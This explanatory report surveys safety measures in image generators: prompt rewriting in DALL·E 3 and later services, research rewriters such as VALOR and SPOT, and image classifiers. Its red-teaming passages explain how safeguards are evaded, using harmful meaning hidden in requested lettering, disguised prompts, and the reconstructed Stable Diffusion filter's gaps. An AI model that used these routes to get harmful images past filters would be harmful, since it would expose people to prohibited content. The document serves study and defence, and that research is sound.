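Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 for violence, 0.8 for self-harm and 0 for everything else. The length of its score vector is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. If the revised prompt scores 0.06 and 0.08, the length falls to 0.1, an absolute change of −90%, while the theme similarity stays at 1 because the scores are in the same proportion. If it scores 0.1 for violence and 0 for self-harm, the absolute change is again −90%, but the theme similarity drops to 0.6. The measures are separate because a rewriter can reduce the intensity of a prompt without changing its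 subject.

The researchers combined 42 adversarial English prompts with three different opening texts modelled on OpenAI's documentation. DALL·E 3 accepted 33, but the paper is unclear on whether this is out of the 42 prompts or the 126 combinations, so the acceptance rate could be 79% or 26%. For the accepted prompts, the mean absolute change was −64.46% and the median was −83.72%.

The median is more informative than the mean here. Half of the prompts lost at least five-sixths of their harm score. Since no score can fall by more than 100%, the mean implies that the scores of the other 16 prompts fell by only about 28–44% on average. Rewriting seems to have softened many prompts drastically and others much less, and it may have made some harsher.

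There is decent evidence that the wording became milder, but weaker evidence that the pictures did. One accepted prompt asked for a photograph of a starving child with broken bones. The revised version described a young person who was "very sad and malnourished with visible fractures" and added that the image should inspire empathy. The theme similarity was 74.35%, and the harm score fell by 97.81%. Yet a picture that follows the revised prompt still shows a starving child with broken bones, because the rewriting greatly changed the tone but hardly changed the subject.

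Length may also have contributed to the fall. The revised prompt was several times longer than the original, and a text classifier may give a lower score to a violent phrase surrounded by harmless description. The researchers could have checked this by adding neutral sentences to the original prompts and scoring them again.

The sample is also small and contains only accepted prompts, because DALL·E 3 returned a revised prompt only with a finished picture. If softened prompts were more likely to pass the later checks, these 33 would overstate how much the model softens harmful prompts in general. The percentage falls in score may also exaggerate the effect. The Moderation API flagged only about 11% of the team's larger collection of 3,402 adversarial prompts, so many of the original scores may have been low, and a large percentage fall from a low score is a small absolute change.

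Settling the matter would require comparing images generated from the original prompts with images generated from the revised ones. Outside researchers could not do this with DALL·E 3 because they couldn't skip its rewriting step. They can do it with openly available image models, which several teams have used to build rewriters that aim to remove harmful content while keeping the rest of the request.

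### Rewriting in current OpenAI systems

The March 2025 switch to native image generation removed the original reason for a separate prompt. DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model that received only text, so ChatGPT had to put everything relevant from the conversation into a paragraph. OpenAI (2025) describes its successor, 4o image generation, as an *autoregressive* model embedded in ChatGPT. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from what came before, which can include the user's messages and uploaded pictures, so in principle ChatGPT does not need to summarise them first.

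OpenAI still rewrites prompts, but only on one of its two routes for developers, the Responses API. There, a conversational model such as GPT-6 Astra receives the user's message and calls a separately named image model, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, as a tool. According to the tool's guide, the conversational model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". Developers can read the result in a `revised_prompt` field, as they could with DALL·E 3, but OpenAI lists no setting that turns the revision off. Developers also pay for the conversational model's work as well as the image.

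The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". This wording doesn't specify which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and asks for a warm style. It is 26 words long, far shorter than Microsoft's description of Seattle. If the conversational model puts the scarf on the wrong animal, a developer can see the mistake in the revised prompt before trying to diagnose the image.

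On the second route, the Image API, developers send their prompt directly to the image model. OpenAI's *Images* reference page still lists the `revised_prompt` field, but with a note that GPT image models don't return it. Something may still rewrite the prompt behind the scenes, but developers on this route can no longer check.

The image model may still fill in what the user left out. GPT-Image-2.6 has a setting called `complexity`, which controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* demonstrates it with a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a stadium. The prompt doesn't describe the trophy, the uniforms or any lettering. On the low setting, the model put a crown on the trophy and a large banner in front of the team. On the default high setting, it moved the "CHAMPIONS" sign into the stands and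 left the foreground to the players. ChatGPT used to make such decisions in text that developers could read. Developers now see only the picture, because the model returns no revised prompt and doesn't support requests for a summary of its reasoning.

Developers can lower the complexity, and OpenAI suggests doing so for small edits, since more planning can introduce unwanted changes. Even the lowest level involves some planning.

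### Google's optional rewriter

According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter for Google's Imagen models used a language model to add detail to the prompt and improve the picture. The page mentions no safety purpose. In Google's web console, users could read and edit the enhanced prompt before generating an image. Developers who used the API could turn the rewriter off with a single setting, although Google warned that the pictures might then be worse and match the prompt less closely.

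In Google's example, the rewriter invented details that the developer had not requested. The developer asked for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, and the rewriter produced a separate prompt for each. One prompt put the raccoon in a tailored tuxedo and the other in a black jacket and bow tie. Both kept Van Gogh's name. The API returned the rewritten text only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words, so developers who wrote longer prompts could not see what the rewriter had changed.

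Google Cloud lists one version of Imagen 3 and three versions of Imagen 4 that had the rewriter on by default. If a third-party programming library's documentation on cljdoc, *llm.sdk.providers.gemini.imagen*, is correct, Google shut these models down on 30 June 2026, with Gemini's image generation as the replacement. The Imagen documentation doesn't make clear whether the Gemini models also rewrite prompts before generating images.

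| Service | Separate rewriting step | Can developers read the revised prompt? | Can they turn rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Azure (retired) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imagen 3 and 4 (reportedly discontinued) | Yes, by default | Only if the original is under 30 words | Yes |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Yes | Yes | No documented setting |
| OpenAI's Image API with GPT image models | None documented | No | Not applicable, though developers can reduce planning |

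### Safety without a visible rewrite

When a language model wrote DALL·E 3's prompts, it put its interpretation of the request into text before the image was generated. A filter could check that text, and a developer could read it to find the cause of a strange result. If the image model interprets the request itself, there may be no such text. A harmless example in OpenAI's guide for GPT-Image-2.6 is a prompt for an outdoor crowd in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969, which is the place and time of the Woodstock festival. The model can infer the setting, but a filter that blocks the word "Woodstock" would miss the prompt because the word isn't in it. A filter that blocks names would likewise miss an unnamed public figure whom the model can identify from context.

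This makes it more important to have checks that don't depend on the wording. The safety reasoning model that OpenAI uses for Images 2.5 can examine the picture as well as the prompt, and it blocks violations rather than substituting something milder. Developers get more information about these blocks than ChatGPT's users got about silent rewrites in 2023. The error message can show whether the request or the picture caused the block and give a broad category such as violence or harassment, but it doesn't include the classifier's score.

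The thinking mode of Images 2.0 is the closest successor to the safety half of DALL·E 3's rewriting. It makes adversarial requests safe by a method that OpenAI calls Safe Completions. OpenAI tested thinking mode and the faster instant mode with the same prompts, which it had designed to provoke violations, and counted the prohibited pictures before any check on the prompt or the picture could block them. In instant mode, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules (685 of 3,112), compared with 6.7% in thinking mode (464 of 6,944). The thinking-mode total is larger because OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in that mode.

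This is better evidence than the softening measurement in one important respect, because the automated grader scored pictures rather than prompts. OpenAI attributes the difference to the safe transformations, but the thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search, and the company did not publish a test that changed only one of these. It also did not report how often the thinking mode altered harmless requests.

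## Rewriters designed to remove harm and keep the request

Several research teams have built rewriters that change a risky prompt just enough to make the image acceptable, a narrower purpose than that of DALL·E 3's rewriter.

### The closest prompt below a limit

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, give the task a precise form. Suppose that a classifier gives each picture *x* a harm score *U*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The risk of a prompt *c* is then the average score of all the pictures that the unmodified image model might produce from it:

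*u*(*c*) = average of *U*(*x*) over pictures *x* generated from *c*

The operator sets a limit, τ (tau). Among all possible rewrites *c*′, the rewriter should return the one that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*c*, *c*′), subject to *u*(*c*′) ≤ τ

Here *d* is the distance in meaning between the two prompts. Lee and colleagues measure it as the angle between the prompts' embeddings, which is 0 for identical prompts and grows as the meanings diverge. If the original prompt already meets the limit, it is the closest acceptable prompt, so the rewriter should leave it unchanged.

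Suppose a user asks for a boxer with a bloody nose raising his arms in the ring, and the limit is 0.05. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Distance from the request | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 0 | 0.40 |
| The boxer has a small cut on his eyebrow | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The boxer has a bruised cheek | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| The boxer has no injury | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| An athlete celebrates a win | 0.80 | 0.01 |

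The first two candidates exceed the limit. The bruised cheek is the closest of the other three, so the user gets a boxer who has clearly been in a fight but isn't bleeding. A looser limit of 0.15 would allow the small cut, and a stricter one of 0.03 would remove the injury.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a method can't reduce the risk without changing the pictures. They measure the change by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new systems give to any set of pictures. Lowering a prompt's risk to τ requires a total variation of at least *u*(*c*) − τ. For the boxer, that is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so at least 35% of the pairs must differ, however the old pictures are paired with the new ones. Prompts already below the limit need no change, which is the argument for rewriting selectively.

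Nobody can solve the problem exactly, because the number of possible rewrites is almost unlimited and measuring the risk of even one would require generating many images from it. Practical methods therefore consider a few rewrites and estimate their risk.

### VALOR: detect, rewrite, check and restyle

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a system called VALOR, which rewrites only the prompts that its filters flag. It works in four steps:

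1. Three filters examine the prompt. One is a blocklist of more than 150 terms, and another compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases. The third has a list of sensitive places and a list of inappropriate acts, and flags a prompt that is close to an entry on both, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
2. A grammar parser looks for prohibitions. A prompt stating that naked running is forbidden can still produce nudity, because image models handle "forbidden" badly.
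3. A language model rewrites the flagged prompt, with different instructions for each kind of problem. It replaces general harm with neutral wording or metaphor, changes the act or the setting if the two clash, and turns a prohibition into a picture of a prohibition sign.
4. The image model generates a picture, and a safety checker examines it. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a request for a respectful, illustrated style and generates another.

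VALOR restyles only once. It records the checker's result for the second image but returns the image either way, so an operator would still need an output classifier that can block images.

Zhao and colleagues tried four small language models as rewriters and four image models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3.5, and PixArt-α. Their main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 16.8% to 0.4%. On the sexual prompts in I2P, it fell from 32.1% to 7.3%. Another table in the paper gives 0% for what appears to be the same test, with no explanation of the difference.

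The team used the *CLIP score* to measure how well the pictures matched the text. The score is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and a text, multiplied by 100. It rose from 26.70 to 27.69 on the sexual prompts, although removing part of a request would normally make the picture match the original words less well. The rise would make more sense if the team had compared the new pictures with the rewritten prompts, but the team doesn't specify which text it used. The score is so far only weak evidence that the rewriter preserved the users' requests.

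Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting added an average of 0.575 to 2.54 seconds per prompt, depending on the models, in a test of 20 prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.8 seconds per picture by itself, so the slowest rewriter more than doubled the wait.

The detection step keeps VALOR from altering every prompt. When the team removed it and rewrote all the prompts in a test of places and acts, the false positive rate was 100%. With detection, the rate was 6.5%, but the system missed 11.2% of the prompts it should have changed.

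The unsafe rates above come from the safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion. The paper doesn't name the checker that triggers the restyling in step 4. If it is the same one, VALOR restyles exactly those pictures that would otherwise count against it. Results from two other classifiers make a real improvement likely, though they don't establish its size. On the sexual prompts, VALOR removed 94.8% of the harmful cases as measured by NudeNet, which detects nudity, and 98.5% as measured by Q16, which detects inappropriate content more broadly.

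The Stable Diffusion checker is less useful for judging results on the test of places and acts. About 63% of those prompts described violations, yet the checker passed at least 84.9% of the pictures made from the original prompts. It screens for explicit content, whereas recognising that a dance is out of place in a parliament requires knowledge of social rules.

### SPOT: search for a nearby safe prompt

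SPOT, the method that Lee and colleagues built, follows the formula more closely. A language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposes 16 rewrites, with instructions to edit only the unsafe parts. The original prompt remains a candidate too. SPOT then gives each candidate a cost:

cost = *d*(*c*, *c*′) + α × max(0, *û*(*c*′) − τ)

SPOT computes *û*, an estimate of the risk based on the text alone, by asking the language model to label the prompt as safe or unsafe and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, the estimate is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33. By default, the weight α is 20 and the limit τ is 0.05.

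For the boxer, the original prompt has a cost of 20 × 0.35 = 7, and the small cut has a cost of 0.15 + 20 × 0.07 = 1.55. The bruised cheek is below the limit, so its cost is just its distance of 0.30, which is again the lowest. However, the formula penalizes candidates over the limit without ruling them out. A candidate with a distance of 0.15 and a risk of 0.055 would be slightly over the limit, but its cost of 0.25 would be lower than the bruised cheek's.

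The search runs for up to three rounds, each starting from the previous winner, and stops early once the estimated risk is within the limit. The image model then generates an image from the winning prompt, and SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that can also examine images), scores it. SPOT accepts an image that scores 0.05 or less and otherwise starts again with new candidates. It needed 1.78 attempts on average. For 3.6% of prompts, it used up its attempts and returned the last image even though it had failed the check.

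Lee and colleagues tested SPOT on three image models with I2P, the Unsafe Diffusion prompts and CoProV2, a successor to CoPro. These are the shares of unsafe pictures without and with SPOT:

| Image model | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 4% | 36% → 6% | 52% → 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 5% | 35% → 6% | 55% → 4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49% → 3% | 31% → 4% | 47% → 2% |

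Four methods of disguising prompts, including MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, raised the unsafe rate on CoProV2 from 4% to at most 6%. An operator can loosen the limit, τ, without retraining, and the unsafe rate rises steadily as τ increases from 0.05 to 0.5.

The final evaluation combined Q16 and NudeNet, neither of which SPOT uses internally, so it was more independent of the method than VALOR's test was. Within SPOT, however, the model that ranks the rewrites and the one that checks the images appear to belong to the same family, so they may miss the same problems.

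SPOT's internal check is also much stricter than the final judge. When the team generated pictures from 1,000 risky prompts without rewriting them, only 4.4% passed the internal check, whereas the final judge accepted about half of such pictures in the main tests. SPOT must therefore change many requests whose pictures the final judge would have allowed. This helps explain the low unsafe rates, but it also means that some users get pictures that are further from what they asked for.

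The team's main measures of preservation don't capture this drawback because they come from 3,000 ordinary captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. SPOT left 97.7% of these captions unchanged, and the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 33.42 to 33.36. These results show that SPOT rarely changes harmless requests, but they don't measure how much of a risky request survives. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the meaning may conflict with meeting the limit when the unsafe content is the point of the request.

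SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.58 seconds with XL, including image generation. A version that also used the image check during the search took 1.93 and 2.51 seconds, respectively. The experiments ran on eight high-end graphics processors, probably with many prompts in parallel, so a single user could wait longer.

### Iterative Prompt Refinement: look at the picture first

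VALOR and SPOT both judge the text before they have a picture. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the image model draws the original prompt first. A vision-language model then looks at both the prompt and the picture, and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. It repeats this with each new picture, up to three times in the main tests.

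Seeing the picture should let the model catch harm from an innocent-looking prompt and keep an acceptable picture from a risky-looking one.

Jeon and colleagues trained the model in two stages. GPT-4.1 first provided examples by deciding, for 3,390 I2P prompts and their pictures, whether to keep the picture or how to revise the prompt. The model then learned by trial and error from a reward based on this score:

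*R* = (1 − Q16 harm score) + β × CLIP similarity to the original prompt

The weight β sets how much similarity counts. The reward for a revision is the new picture's score minus the old one's, while keeping the picture gives a fixed reward of 0.3, which discourages changes that bring little benefit. If a picture has a harm score of 0.9 and a revision would reduce it to 0.2, revising gains 0.7, minus any loss of similarity. If the harm score is only 0.2, removing all the harm gains just 0.2, so keeping the picture gives a higher reward.

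The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 300 I2P prompts. *Similarity* is a score from BLIP, another model that compares pictures with text. POSI is an earlier rewriter that works from the text alone.

| Method | Unsafe pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | not listed |
| POSI | 24% | 0.230 |
| One revision, small model | 18% | 0.233 |
| Three revisions, small model | 13% | 0.212 |
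| Three revisions, larger model | 16% | 0.239 |

More revisions made the pictures safer but moved them further from the request. The three-billion-parameter model accepted a picture within three revisions for only 15% of prompts, so it usually kept rewriting until it reached the limit. The seven-billion-parameter model accepted one within three revisions for 89% of prompts. It was three percentage points less safe but stayed closer to the request.

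The unsafe rate combines Q16 and NudeNet, and Q16 also supplied the training reward. The model may therefore have learned to avoid whatever Q16 flags, including harmless features, and to leave in harm that Q16 misses. Jeon and colleagues recognised this problem and also scored pictures with a classifier not used in training, but the rates above depend on Q16.

The method also has to generate another picture for each revision, so a prompt that goes through all three revisions needs four pictures instead of one.

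### The same tests for all three

Lee and colleagues ran VALOR, Iterative Prompt Refinement and POSI alongside their own method on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | No rewriting | POSI | VALOR | Iterative Prompt Refinement | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures, CoProV2 | 51% | 16% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Unsafe pictures, I2P | 36% | 15% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Unsafe pictures, Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 19% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
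| Harmless captions left unchanged | – | 25.9% | 92.4% | 54.9% | 97.7% |
| CLIP score on harmless captions | 33.42 | 28.49 | 33.28 | 30.10 | 33.36 |

VALOR did worse here than in its own paper, although the prompts and the judge were different. Iterative Prompt Refinement let through about half as many unsafe pictures as VALOR, but it altered almost half of the harmless captions even though it had access to the picture. Its unsafe rates may be artificially low because the judge again includes Q16.

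SPOT had the lowest unsafe rates, changed the fewest harmless captions, and was 22.4% faster than VALOR and 61.1% faster than Iterative Prompt Refinement. But Lee and colleagues chose its settings using CoProV2 and ran the competing methods themselves, so the gaps could be smaller in an independent test.

Refusing prompts can be almost as safe as rewriting them. Under the same judge, Latent Guard, which blocks prompts, had an unsafe rate of 6% on CoProV2 but 16% on I2P. The main advantage of a rewriter is that the user still gets a useful picture. These tests measure usefulness only indirectly, through automatic similarity scores.

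### Words that must appear in the picture

A rewriter can usually paraphrase anything in a prompt except specific words the user wants drawn in the picture, as on a poster or a shop sign. Changing even one of those words could make the picture useless.

An image model should render requested text only as lettering. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, found that models often also draw what the text describes. In one harmless example, the user requests a bus station with a large sign that mentions a brown leather suitcase, and the model also draws a suitcase in the station.

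The researchers tested this with 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog or making the whole picture a watercolour. They mentioned each goal only in the lettering and tried six prompts for it. Software masked the lettering in the picture, and a vision-language model judged whether the goal appeared anywhere else. At least one of the six prompts worked for 59 of the 60 goals on both OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. On four openly available models, at least one prompt worked for between 71.7% and 95.0% of the goals.

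The effect was common in single attempts too, not only under the generous criterion of one success in six. Across all the prompts, the average score for the presence of the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.67 for Nano Banana 2. Bad spelling can't explain the effect either, because in the strongest cases on these two systems, the model also drew the key words correctly 92% of the time.

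Li and colleagues then tested whether rewriting removes harmful meaning from lettering. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 120 prompts from each of five collections of direct harmful requests, plus 120 prompts that described a harmless scene with harmful meaning only in the lettering. Two text classifiers judged the prompts before and after rewriting. Four openly available models then drew the rewritten prompts, and image classifiers judged the results.

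| Where the harmful meaning was | Unsafe prompts before rewriting | Unsafe prompts after | Unsafe pictures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (average of five collections) | 100% | 42.7% | 34.5% |
| Lettering only | 98.3% | 87.5% | 52.5% |

The researchers told GPT-5.4 to preserve the objects, actions, style and details of the request, and did not ask it to remove harm. The fall from 100% to 42.7% therefore came from the model's own tendency to soften such prompts. The share of prompts that remained unsafe ranged from 20.8% to 66.7% across the collections. A rewriter with explicit safety instructions, like VALOR's, might do better on both kinds of prompt.

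The 87.5% also partly reflects how the team measured harm. The text classifiers read the whole prompt, including the lettering, so a rewriter that copied the words would tend to leave the prompt flagged. The pictures are stronger evidence, because prompts with harmful lettering led to more unsafe pictures than any of the five collections did, for all four models. Still, an automated agent had searched for lettering that would work, with up to two attempts per goal, so ordinary requests for signs and posters would rarely have this effect.

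Lettering adds a second condition to the earlier formula, that the rewrite must contain certain words exactly as the user wrote them. If those words push the risk above the limit regardless of the surrounding scene, no candidate meets both conditions, and the rewriter has to change the lettering, accept the risk or refuse. DALL·E 3's reported instructions made an exception for lettering by letting a public figure's name stay if it would appear only as text in the image.

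A check on the finished picture can still catch the result. But when a picture fails, VALOR, SPOT and Iterative Prompt Refinement all try another prompt, which may not help if the new prompt has to keep the lettering.

Li and colleagues tried to solve the conflict inside the image model instead. In FLUX-2-dev, the general scene takes shape early in noise removal, before the letters become legible. They therefore masked the most important parts of the lettering's embedding for the first 20 steps, then restored them so the model could draw the letters.

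On 120 prompts with harmful lettering, this reduced the share in which the lettering's meaning spread into the scene from 97.5% to 65.0%. The share of requested words that appeared correctly stayed about the same, at 76–77%. On two sets of 100 harmless prompts, the share of correct words fell from 98.5% to 95.0% and from 93.7% to 86.7%, with the larger drop where pictures contained several pieces of text.

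The method still fails in about two-thirds of cases, and the researchers tested it on only one model. It also requires access to the model's internals. For providers without that access, Li and colleagues suggest a rewriter that accounts for this leakage, but they leave it to future work.

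## Checking the finished image

An output classifier examines the picture itself, so it doesn't have to predict the result from the prompt. The early classifiers described here looked mainly for sexual content. Newer ones can check a picture against a written policy, though their accuracy varies widely by type of harm.

### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so software can compare a picture directly with a word. The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022 works this way. Its developers published the code without documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed the rule:

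1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding, *x*.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between *x* and each of 17 stored embeddings, which represent prohibited concepts.
3. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the filter blacks out the picture.

The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. The measure has a maximum of 1, but even a well-matched picture and text tend to have a modest CLIP similarity. In Lee and colleagues' tests of SPOT, the similarity between harmless captions and the pictures made from them averaged about 0.33.

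Three more embeddings represent children. If a picture is close to one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. With *c* for a concept, *t* for its threshold and *a* for this adjustment, the filter blocks a picture if, for any concept:

similarity(*x*, *c*) > *t* − *a*

The threshold for "nude" is 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 to that word would normally pass. If the picture also resembled a child, the threshold would be 0.18 and the filter would block it.

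The developers stored the concepts only as embeddings, so users could not read them. Rando and colleagues recovered them by running a long list of words through the same text encoder and looking for matching embeddings. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and made close guesses at the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex.

The filter therefore had no concept for violence. In the team's tests, it did not block violent or gory pictures, even of children, because its stricter thresholds for children applied only to sexual content. Anyone who built the filter into an application could easily have assumed it covered gore. Its developers told the team that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

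The filter also made mistakes about nudity. It represents the whole picture with one embedding, so a detailed scene with some nudity in it can end up far from the word "nude". One such scene got through about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts, which nobody had intended.

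### Training DALL·E 3's classifier

DALL·E 3's output classifier checks for what OpenAI calls racy content, meaning pictures that could contain nudity or sexual material. Like Stable Diffusion's filter, it starts with CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI kept the encoder frozen, so training did not change it, and added a small model that turns the embedding into a safety score. This model learns from labelled pictures which features of the embedding matter, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter measures a picture's distance from fixed words. The quality of the small model therefore depends heavily on the labels.

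The first labels came from running a text moderation API on the prompts, and some were wrong. Checking every image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how likely an image is to be racy. The service also gives a yes-or-no answer, but OpenAI found this unreliable for its purposes. Instead, it ranked the images in each group by Microsoft's score, sampled 1,024 of them evenly, and had people check these. It used the results to set its own score threshold, then relabelled the rest of the dataset with it.

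OpenAI's classifier also missed some pictures in which only a small area was offensive, a weakness that detailed scenes had exposed in Stable Diffusion's filter. To make training examples of this kind, OpenAI collected 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures and kept those that an earlier classifier had scored most clearly. It then pasted a racy picture over a random fifth of each harmless one.

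If every training image with a pasted rectangle had contained prohibited content, the classifier could have learned to detect the rectangle instead. OpenAI therefore made a harmless version of each example by pasting another harmless picture into the same place. The two versions differ only in what the rectangle contains, so the classifier has to use its contents to tell them apart.

The last change, made after training, was to check more of each picture. The classifier had been examining only a square from the middle, which leaves out nearly half the area of a picture almost twice as wide as it is high. The improved version examines three squares (left, centre and right, or top, centre and bottom) and uses the highest of the three scores. Rando and colleagues had suggested something similar for Stable Diffusion, dividing a picture into its components and checking each one.

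The next table shows the results as OpenAI added each step to the previous ones. "Trial images" come from early users of DALL·E 3, and the 64 hard images are all racy, many with only a small offensive area. The AUC is multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50.

| Version | AUC, trial images | Racy trial images caught | Hard images caught | False positive rate, first evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
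| Labels mostly from prompts | 63.7 | 73.5% | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| + tuned training settings | 73.9 | 83.0% | 7 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| + relabelled pictures | 81.1 | 89.8% | 24 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| + more cleaned data | 82.6 | 92.5% | 31 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| + cut-and-paste pictures | 85.1 | 92.5% | 41 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
| + three crops | not reported | 93.9% | 50 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

Tuning the training settings raised the AUC most, by 10.2 points. Relabelling helped the classifier catch 17 more hard images, the largest gain, and reduced false positives the most. With more cleaned data, it caught seven more hard images, but the false positive rate rose by one percentage point. As intended, the cut-and-paste pictures helped it catch ten more hard images, but they didn't change detection on the trial images.

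The three crops helped the final version of OpenAI's classifier catch nine more hard images, but helped the starting version catch only one more. Showing a classifier more of the picture doesn't help much if it can't recognise what is there.

On the first evaluation set, the false positive rate fell by more than half while the detection rate hardly changed, from 88.9% to 88.1%, so these gains did not come simply from moving the threshold. The measured gain depends heavily on the test set, however. On a set of red-team images, the AUC rose only from 98.4 for the starting version to 98.8 for the cut-and-paste version, so a test on those images alone would have shown almost no progress.

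The effect of the three crops on false positives is also uncertain. Taking the highest of three scores can only raise a picture's score or leave it unchanged, so it should normally produce more false positives. The reported rate stayed at exactly 10.4%, as it would if the pictures in that set were square and all three crops were identical. The 64 hard images can't show whether false positives increase, because none of them is harmless.

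### Regenerating a flagged picture

When DALL·E 3 made a second attempt at a flagged picture, the same classifier steered the result. OpenAI based this step on *classifier guidance*, an established technique for diffusion models. In its general form, the image model removes some noise as usual, and the system then adjusts the half-finished picture:

new picture = usual picture − *s* × gradient of the harm score

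The *gradient* shows how fast the harm score would rise if each number in the picture increased. Subtracting it moves the picture in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and the strength *s* sets how far. If *s* is too small, the same problem can return, and if it is too large, the picture can drift from the prompt or lose quality. Because the adjustment repeats over many steps, it can change a pose or clothing while the scene is still forming.

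The technique risks lowering a picture's score by moving it into one of the classifier's blind spots instead of making it milder. OpenAI published pairs of pictures in which the second was visibly more modest, so the technique makes pictures milder at least some of the time.

OpenAI tested the launch system with prompts that seemed harmless but tended to produce suggestive images, and 0.7% still did. (This is separate from the 0.7% for public figures reported earlier.) The company describes the result as a drop but gives no starting rate, so we can't tell how large the improvement was. The figure also covers the whole launch system, not regeneration alone. And because the company's evaluations relied on output classifiers, they may have missed the same kinds of images as the classifier used to steer regeneration.

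### Judging a picture against a written policy

The DALL·E 3 classifier learned a single boundary from its training labels. If a provider changes its rules on, say, swimwear, it may have to label new pictures and retrain the classifier. With a vision-language model, the provider can instead supply the rule as text along with the picture.

Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describes an openly available judge with four billion parameters. Its input is a picture, one written policy and the question of whether the picture violates it. The default policies cover sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. The model has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", and software converts the probabilities of these two words into a score. With the temperature setting at 1, the formula is:

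score = (*p*(Yes) + α) ÷ (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No) + 2α)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75 when α is 0. Setting α to 0.1 gives 0.7 ÷ 1.0 = 0.7. A larger α pulls the score towards 0.5, which keeps it from overstating how certain the answer is.

Google trained the model on about 10,000 generated pictures per policy and 120,000 real ones, with labels from the larger Gemini 2 Flash. Google also added pictures made from prompts that had caused errors in an earlier ShieldGemma. The operator can write other policies, but Google trained the model only on the default three.

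LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) has a longer default policy with nine categories, including hate, self-harm and animal cruelty. For each category, the policy lists what an image should not show and what it can. An operator can move an item from one list to the other, for instance to allow cannabis where it is legal. LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written reason.

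Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard to follow the written policy by taking pictures that broke a rule, rewriting the policy to permit that category, and changing the correct answer to "safe". A model that ignored the policy would get these examples wrong. When people reviewed LlavaGuard's output on several collections of real and generated pictures, they agreed with 88% of its ratings and 81% of its reasons.

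Both teams report *precision*, the share of flagged pictures that are prohibited, and *recall*, the share of prohibited pictures that the model flags (one minus the miss rate). Each model did best on the test its own developers built. On their own test set, Helff and colleagues measured a precision of 88% and a recall of 91% for the larger LlavaGuard model. On Google's test for violence, with Google's policy as input, LlavaGuard caught every violent picture, but only 40% of the pictures it flagged were violent. ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% on the same test.

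### Comparisons on other test sets

For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures and labelled them by hand under 11 categories from an earlier OpenAI content policy. Classifiers trained only on real photographs, such as NudeNet, did worse on generated pictures. Artistic styles and grids of several small pictures were among the causes of their errors.

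The labels were uncertain because annotators disagreed about the same pictures. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so no classifier can match these labels perfectly.

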